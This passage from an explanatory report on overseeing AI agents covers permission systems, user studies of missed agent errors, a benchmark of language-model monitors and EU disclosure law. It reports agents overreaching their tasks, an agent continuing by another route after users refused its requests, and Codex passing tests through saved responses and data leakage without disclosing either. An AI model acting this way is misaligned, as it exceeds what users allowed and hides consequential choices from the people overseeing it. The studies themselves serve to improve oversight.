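Anthropic designed or commissioned these studies, drew the conclusions and sells the product. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping to ask, which it advertises in the announcement as an advantage of auto mode. Outside firms did some of the security testing, and Anthropic acknowledges limits in the announcement, where it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, the comparison with human reviewers needs to be repeated independently before anyone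 relies on the exact figures.

If the result holds up, moving approval to a classifier could make users safer, but they would supervise less and depend more on Anthropic's choice of what to block.

### Three ways to ask permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment comparing several permission systems. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

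One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | User approves each action | Model screens actions first | User sets rules in advance |
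|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach that the user or the rules blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that the user approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The users who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, even though rules might seem to give users the most control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually approved the action. Users in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

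Yan cautions that the approval rates in the last row are not directly comparable. People who had chosen "never" received no prompt, so the prompts went to people who were more willing to consider the action. This can't fully explain the difference, because even if every action without a prompt had counted as a refusal, the group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still well above 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

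Fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. In the group where a model screened the agent's actions, people saw just over half as many prompts as the first group and approved slightly more of the overreach. So when an automatic approval classifier passes a doubtful action to the user, the user may still approve it. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks such an action first, which may protect people better.

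Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Perceived and effective oversight again differed, because the people with the weakest protection did not realize it was weaker.

Not every approval was a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of the people prompted about a call to the airport to confirm a flight allowed it, and many may have wanted the call made. Participants had no real money or messages at risk. Yan assigned most of them at random but later added people only to the group that set rules. Without those extra people, the difference between that group and the first group was slightly larger, at 25 percentage points instead of 20. The difference between the group that set rules and the group with a screening model was less certain, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Developers might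 do better because they know more about the commands they are asked to approve.

### What an approval proves

A product's records may list an action as "approved by the user", but this is weak evidence of informed consent, which requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and have a fair chance to refuse. Often the permission prompt itself doesn't tell them enough. For example, an agent might write a program called cleanup.py and ask for permission to run it. The prompt can show the full command without showing the code in the file, which determines what the command does. A developer who approves it without reading the file doesn't know what they are agreeing to.

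An approval may also cover much more than the user intended. Someone who selects "don't ask again" when the agent runs a Python program may allow it to run any Python program later, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic treats permission this broad as practically the same as allowing every command, and Claude Code's auto mode does not apply such rules. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt.

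Earlier approvals are a poor guide to what someone wants now. Anthropic's engineering post gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The user has asked for tidier changes but has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, even if they once allowed something similar. Salerno and colleagues make the same point about software that learns from repeated clicks, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry each time.

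An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Developers can refuse a single command with one click, but they may have no equally simple way to rule out every other means of getting the same result.

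Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo an action, and how. For the deleted branches, a prompt could say that they are on the shared server and that two of them contain work that exists nowhere else. A developer who approved after reading that would at least have known that the deletion could permanently destroy work.

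## Experiments on whether people catch errors they could see

A fuller permission prompt or a longer action trail helps only if people notice the problems it shows. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people everything they needed to find an error and counting how often they found it. In the largest of these projects, participants who were not shown how a system worked were better at correcting its worst mistake than participants who were.

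### A price model with visible workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. The model added up fixed amounts for a flat's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

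In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the amounts the model used, two saw only its predictions, and one had no model. Within each pair, one group's model used two features and the other's used eight. Everyone saw the same full description of each flat. Participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of 12 more flats, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

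The last two flats were unusual. Both had a single bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not.

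The later experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the workings make people worse at correcting the large mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Yes |
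| 4, with warning | 403 | A red message pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers drew people's attention away from the flat, though the evidence is indirect because they did not measure what people looked at. They also considered anchoring, in which a number someone already has in mind influences their estimate. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just written down a high guess at its prediction, which might have raised their own estimate. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the effect remained, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

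This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, assigned people at random, showed each group the same predictions for the flats used in the comparison, and found the harmful effect three times. The study is also close to a direct test of concealment, although it measured people's estimates and not how carefully they checked.

But the researchers hid only the model's arithmetic, and the clue to the mistake was in the description of the flat, which everyone could see. With a chatbot, the clue is often in the part the user can't see, such as the search query used to find a list of restaurants. The experiments show that accurate extra information can distract people from a clue they already have, but they don't show what happens when a product hides the clue.

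The researchers found the model's weakness from its visible workings, which showed how much it added for a bathroom, and chose flats that would expose the problem. An auditor who studies a system in advance could do the same, even if people pricing one flat after another do not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the workings available on request, warning users about unusual cases and asking for their own estimate first.

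### Reading an agent's trail

An agent's action trail contains more clues than the price model's arithmetic did, but can be much longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web and runs code. The agent's trail includes the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

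#### The full trail

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

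The trail could also be wrong. One participant ordering a pizza believed the trail's record that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained two.

Participants found the trail long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw from the trail that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway and not check further.

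#### Three kinds of summary

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries, with the full trail available beside it.

| Summary | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
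| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with its own set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Each figure for wrong answers is based on only about two dozen judgments.

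When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Lee and See described this kind of inference, from sound methods to good results. Here it misled people because they had seen the methods only in outline. A flowchart can show that an agent looked up reviews of six hiking trails without showing that it misread one of them.

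Preferences were again a poor guide. On average, participants liked the full trail least of the displays. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them verify an answer, the full trail came first.

#### The final interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and the assumptions to the matching passages and screenshots in the trail. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trail and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

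The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = (average with new interface − average with ordinary trail) / s × (1 − 3 / (4n − 9))

Here s is the combined standard deviation, a measure of that variation, and n is the total number of measurements. The last factor corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This formula is for two separate sets of measurements, but for overall accuracy the researchers used a paired version.

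People took an average of 271 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the ordinary trail and 230 seconds with the new interface, a difference of −41 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives a standardized difference of −0.67, or −0.65 after correcting for the small number of measurements (26).

| | Ordinary trail | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
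| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The calculations also appear to treat several judgments by the same person as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are.

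The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trail and the same number with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trail and none with the new interface.

The new interface may also have removed a useful signal. With the ordinary trail, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than about the right ones (5.05), so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, their confidence was about the same for wrong answers (4.82) and right ones (4.71). Each average comes from between 11 and 24 judgments, so the pattern needs a larger test.

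Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements misled participants. They had written the checklists by hand to follow the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, it still got a tick. They also point out that many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the two versions. People who use an agent to save time would probably do this less often.

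### Code that passed its checks

Participants in these studies had to work through a long record. But the programmers in the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden defects even though they had only a short piece of code to check.

Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

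Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

#### The refund that disappeared

In one task, the code had to calculate how much each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too. The amounts below are made up.

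| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges of $50 and $30 | $80 | $80 | No |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 | Yes |

Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code might not expose the defect. The test with a cancelled charge is better chosen because it tests one of the task's own rules, but it is the wrong rule. The third test takes no longer to write than the others, but it is hard to suspect a problem with the refunds in the first place.

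Nine of the 12 people who had this version of the task fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in timetable code that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Testing the code with two classes that overlap, or two with a gap between them, would not reveal the defect. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is not an estimate of how many bugs programmers miss at work.

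#### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Furthest point reached | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a different risk | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
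| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the person never made a check aimed at a particular risk. Someone produced evidence of the defect and failed to recognise it in only five cases. The requirements and all the code were already available, so showing people more would probably not have helped much. They needed a reason to suspect a particular rule.

Expertise seems to help people fix silent defects, though the groups compared were small. The seven people who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of these defects, while the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

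Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. Their checks were better targeted, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so using confidence to measure oversight would have missed the improvement.

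#### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This fits the insurance example, in which the expected chance of error rises after a failure and falls after a success.

But the figures come from groups of 12 and six people, and a few weaker programmers among the six could account for much of the gap. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure came first. The researchers call the fading effect suggestive. Some participants also checked less because nothing depended on the result. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more in a serious case.

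### The missing comparison

Everyone in the two 2026 projects had access to the evidence. The programmers could read the code, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies could open the trail. The results therefore show that people miss many errors even when they can check the evidence, but they don't show how many more people would miss without it. A group that saw only the agent's final answers might have caught far fewer than 13 out of 24, or it might have caught about as many by redoing the tasks in a browser.

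The apartment experiments and the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang both included people who saw less of how the AI model had reached its answer. In the hiring experiment, seeing the model's reasoning made people defer to it slightly more. But participants in these experiments already had the fact that the model had failed to take into account, such as the odd number of bathrooms or the candidate's personality rating. The experiments did not test what happens when a product reveals a fact that the user would otherwise lack, such as an outdated memory or an estimated ticket price.

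### Pointing people to the choices that matter

The red message in the apartment experiment worked because it directed people to one odd fact. An agent's trail may contain hundreds of steps, so someone or something has to decide which of them deserve such a message. In Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, the candidates for this job are other language models, called monitors. The researchers built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that a coding agent made without putting them to its user. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

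- **SpecGAP.** The researchers delete several requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer explains, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap.** The documentation is complete, but the code departs from it in five places and still passes its tests. For example, a program might accept answers that are similar in meaning when it should require an exact match.
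- **FeedbackTrace.** The monitor reads the record of a real session up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to identify the agent's decision that led to the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

FeedbackTrace is the closest to everyday supervision. The table gives results for five of the eight monitors. Two other language models scored each monitor's description against the decision human reviewers had settled on, giving 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. The last two columns show how often a monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. The "organised record" presents the same session grouped by task, with each request next to the agent's actions and replies.

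| Monitor | Match, original record | Match, organised record | Evidence found, original record | Evidence found, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.49 | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 | 0.28 | 34% | 37% |

Even the best monitors cited none of the correct evidence in about two sessions out of five. For three of the monitors, the average success rate with the original record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The organised record raised the rate for the longest sessions to 53%, without any training and without using a language model to organise it. The arrangement of a record therefore affects how well software can check it, as well as how well people can.

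Monitors in a real product would have a harder task in one respect, because they would need to stay silent when nothing is wrong. In the tests, monitors were told that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising and that there were exactly five changes in SilentSwap. The scores therefore show how well a monitor finds something it knows is there. However, the scores may understate what monitors can do, since Sun and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off or set to low.

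A more serious limitation is that every FeedbackTrace decision is one that a user noticed and objected to. These sessions can't show how well monitors would find the decisions that users never notice, which matter most for hidden state. SilentSwap partly fills this gap because its changes don't depend on anyone's complaint, but the researchers planted them.

Sun and colleagues also connected their method to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex's tests of an outside service passed because they reused saved responses, and Codex had never contacted the live service. In another, data reserved for testing a model had been included in its training data, which made the model look better than it was. Codex disclosed the problem in none of the five tasks when it worked alone and in all five with the added review. These demonstrations, run by the people who built the tool,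 show that useful disclosures are possible, but not how often they would occur or whether users would act on them.

The results support selective disclosure, which means showing the user a few consequential choices, with the evidence for each, and keeping the rest of the record available. They are also a reason not to let the short list replace the full record. A rough calculation illustrates why, though it combines figures from different experiments.

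In Yan's study of permission systems, people blocked 54% of the overreaching actions that a screening model passed on to them. If a monitor flagged 60% of an agent's mistakes, and users stopped flagged mistakes at the same rate and checked nothing else, they would stop 0.60 × 54%, or about 32%, of all the mistakes. That is lower than the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed without a monitor. If users also checked the unflagged work as well as those programmers did, they would stop another 0.40 × 39%, or about 16%, for a total of 48%.

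Much therefore depends on whether users read an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong. When the interface listed few or no assumptions, two participants in the last Magentic-UI study worried that it had left something out.

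## What European law requires users to be told

Providers mostly choose how much of this information to show. In the European Union, two laws limit that choice, though neither has a general rule about hidden state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The AI Act sets duties for those who build and use AI systems, the heaviest of which apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness.

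Two people in Vienna can illustrate what the laws cover. The first is an invented example, who uses ChatGPT to find restaurants and compare insurance. The second is a real woman whom the EU's Court of Justice calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

### Asking for a copy

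Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it is processing their personal data and, if so, obtain a copy. Article 12 gives the company one month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex or the person has made several.

A ChatGPT user's copy of their data should include past chats and stored memories. The 80 people in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to obtain their files. Because the right covers the data themselves, a summary that leaves out details, like the one ChatGPT now displays, should not be enough.

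Article 15 does not distinguish between what people told a company and what the company worked out about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice indicated that CK could use the right of access to obtain the credit profile the company had created of her. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user should be able to obtain a written inference such as "User likes Nirvana", or the age category that OpenAI has assigned to them. This is an interpretation, since the case was about credit, but it follows the judgment closely. It is much less certain that a user could obtain a guess that exists only in a model's activations, because the provider may have no readable record of it.

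The copy must not harm other people's rights, which matters if, for example, a connected email account contains a friend's description of an illness. Trade secrets can also limit access. But according to the GDPR's preamble, these concerns should not lead a company to refuse all information, and the Court expects the company to look for an answer that protects both sides.

### CK's credit score

CK also wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the company told her nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a second court noticed that the score she had received suggested very good credit, although the operator had refused her a €10 contract.

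That court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far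 a change in the personal data would have altered the result.

Suppose a company scores applicants with points and accepts anyone with at least 60. An applicant has 54, and each year at the same address adds two. The company could tell her that three more years at her address would have been enough. This is useful to her and does not reveal the whole formula, much as pinning a trait in TalkTuner showed the trait's effect without displaying the model's calculations. But a company that chose which factor to mention could pick the address and not mention a larger penalty for her age, although it would still have to make clear that it had used her age.

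The company also cannot withhold information just by claiming that it is a trade secret or includes other people's data. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Why most chatbot answers fall outside the ruling

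The ruling applies to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court reads this definition broadly. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court decided in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer.

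Even on a broad reading, a list of restaurants is not a decision about the user, who still chooses where to eat. The same is probably true of bad insurance advice, even if it costs the user $200, and of the TalkTuner chatbot's answer about flights to Hawaii, because the user would still have been the one to book.

Article 15 requires an explanation of the logic "at least in those cases", so a court could extend the duty to other kinds of profiling. Of the examples so far, OpenAI's age prediction is the most likely to be covered, because software alone can move an adult into a restricted version of ChatGPT. It is unclear whether this affects the adult significantly enough to qualify, especially since they can reverse it by verifying their age.

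### What the AI Act adds

Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies to ordinary chatbots, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples. People who open ChatGPT on purpose presumably know this already. Any required notice does not have to mention memory, tools or the model in use. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. These marks help software recognise the material as AI-generated but do not show users how the system produced it.

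Articles 13 and 14 cover only high-risk systems, and the information goes mainly to the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority and not for private purposes. In a case like CK's, the deployer might be the phone operator. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The system must also come with clear, complete instructions. These must include the accuracy the provider measured and any changes it has planned, but Article 13 gives the rejected customer no right to see the instructions.

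The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the article on human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect problems, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Making users aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's test of permission prompts supports this concern. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and reminding them that people tend to over-rely on AI would not have reduced the number of prompts.

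The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision using the system's output, as when a bank employee weighs an AI credit score against other information.

It is narrower in other ways. It covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and not all of those. The person must also consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law must not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that the right's practical effect may therefore be limited. Credit assessment is on the list, but the right might still not cover CK's case, because a fixed formula written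 by people may not count as an AI system.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU changed some of the Act's dates through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. The table follows the final text from the Council of the EU (2026).

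| Duty | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: access to personal data, and explanation of automated decisions | 2018 | Yes |
| Article 50: notice that one is dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Article 50: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes, for all from 2 December |
| Article 86: explanation of certain decisions | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text | Unclear |
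| Articles 13 and 14: instructions and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | No |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. The text supports two readings of whether people can use that right yet. One is that they can, since Annex III already lists the systems it covers. The other is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, so there is nothing yet to explain.

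The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely without being subject to these rules.

In December 2026, both the ChatGPT user and CK can rely on the GDPR. The ChatGPT user can also rely on Article 50, though it may not help much, and CK may be able to rely on Article 86.

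### What the law covers and what it leaves out

The table shows how these rules apply to the main kinds of hidden state. An asterisk marks an entry based on interpretation rather than on clear wording or a ruling.

| Hidden state | The company must disclose without a request | The user can request | For high-risk systems only | Not clearly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | That it collects personal data, and why | A copy of the stored data | Nothing specific | Which memories shaped a particular answer |
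| Inferred traits | The existence and logic of automated decisions under Article 22 | Written traits\*, and an explanation of such decisions | An explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, on request | Guesses that exist only in activations |
| Tools | Who receives personal data, at least by category | Personal data in stored search queries\* | Instructions for the deployer | Which tools were available, and whether one ran |
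| Model changes | Some lasting changes, under consumer law\* | Nothing specific | Changes planned in advance, for the deployer | A different model for a single message; a new system prompt |
| Uncertainty | Nothing specific | A stored score about the user, such as the confidence of an age prediction\* | Measured accuracy, for the deployer | The chance that a particular answer is wrong |

The 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, listed in the table under consumer law, requires traders to inform consumers clearly of certain changes to a service during a contract, and to do so in advance if a change makes the service noticeably worse. Withdrawing a model that people had paid to use might count as such a change. The directive is harder to apply to a router that switches models for one message and then switches back. Some companies publish their system prompts, which none of the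 laws in the table requires.

Users have the strongest rights to information about memory because it consists of personal data. Their rights are weakest for model changes and uncertainty, which affect whether an answer is right but usually aren't information about the user. Even for memory, a user can obtain the list of what ChatGPT has stored but has no clear right to learn which item led it to search for vegan restaurants instead of restaurants in general.

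### Should companies have to disclose more?

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they cannot see why a system made it. CK's case supports this. The explanation she received did not match the decision, and although she won in 2019, the dispute was still before the courts in 2025.

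For chatbots, the stronger argument is that access comes too late. A right of access helps only people who suspect a problem and ask, and a copy of their data that arrives a month later can't help someone choose a restaurant tonight.

There are three main objections to wider disclosure. Details of a safeguard can help people evade it, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Explanations can also give away trade secrets, even when each one reveals little. In the points example, a competitor who collected enough answers about addresses, ages and incomes could work out much of the formula. And people may not read what they are told. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, and a long legal notice would probably get less attention than a prompt that interrupts their work.

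These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they apply less to a short note beside an answer. A note such as "Used: you are vegan" would reveal no formula and would help an attacker very little. It would also be easier to read than a privacy policy, though users might still ignore it.

Regulators could inspect information that is too sensitive or too technical for users. The AI Office is the Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act. Under the Omnibus, it can order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent experts to help. But it can use these powers only to enforce duties in the Act. Article 50 does not require the provider of an ordinary chatbot to disclose which memories, tools or model produced an answer, so the AI Office could not penalise a provider under that article for hiding them.
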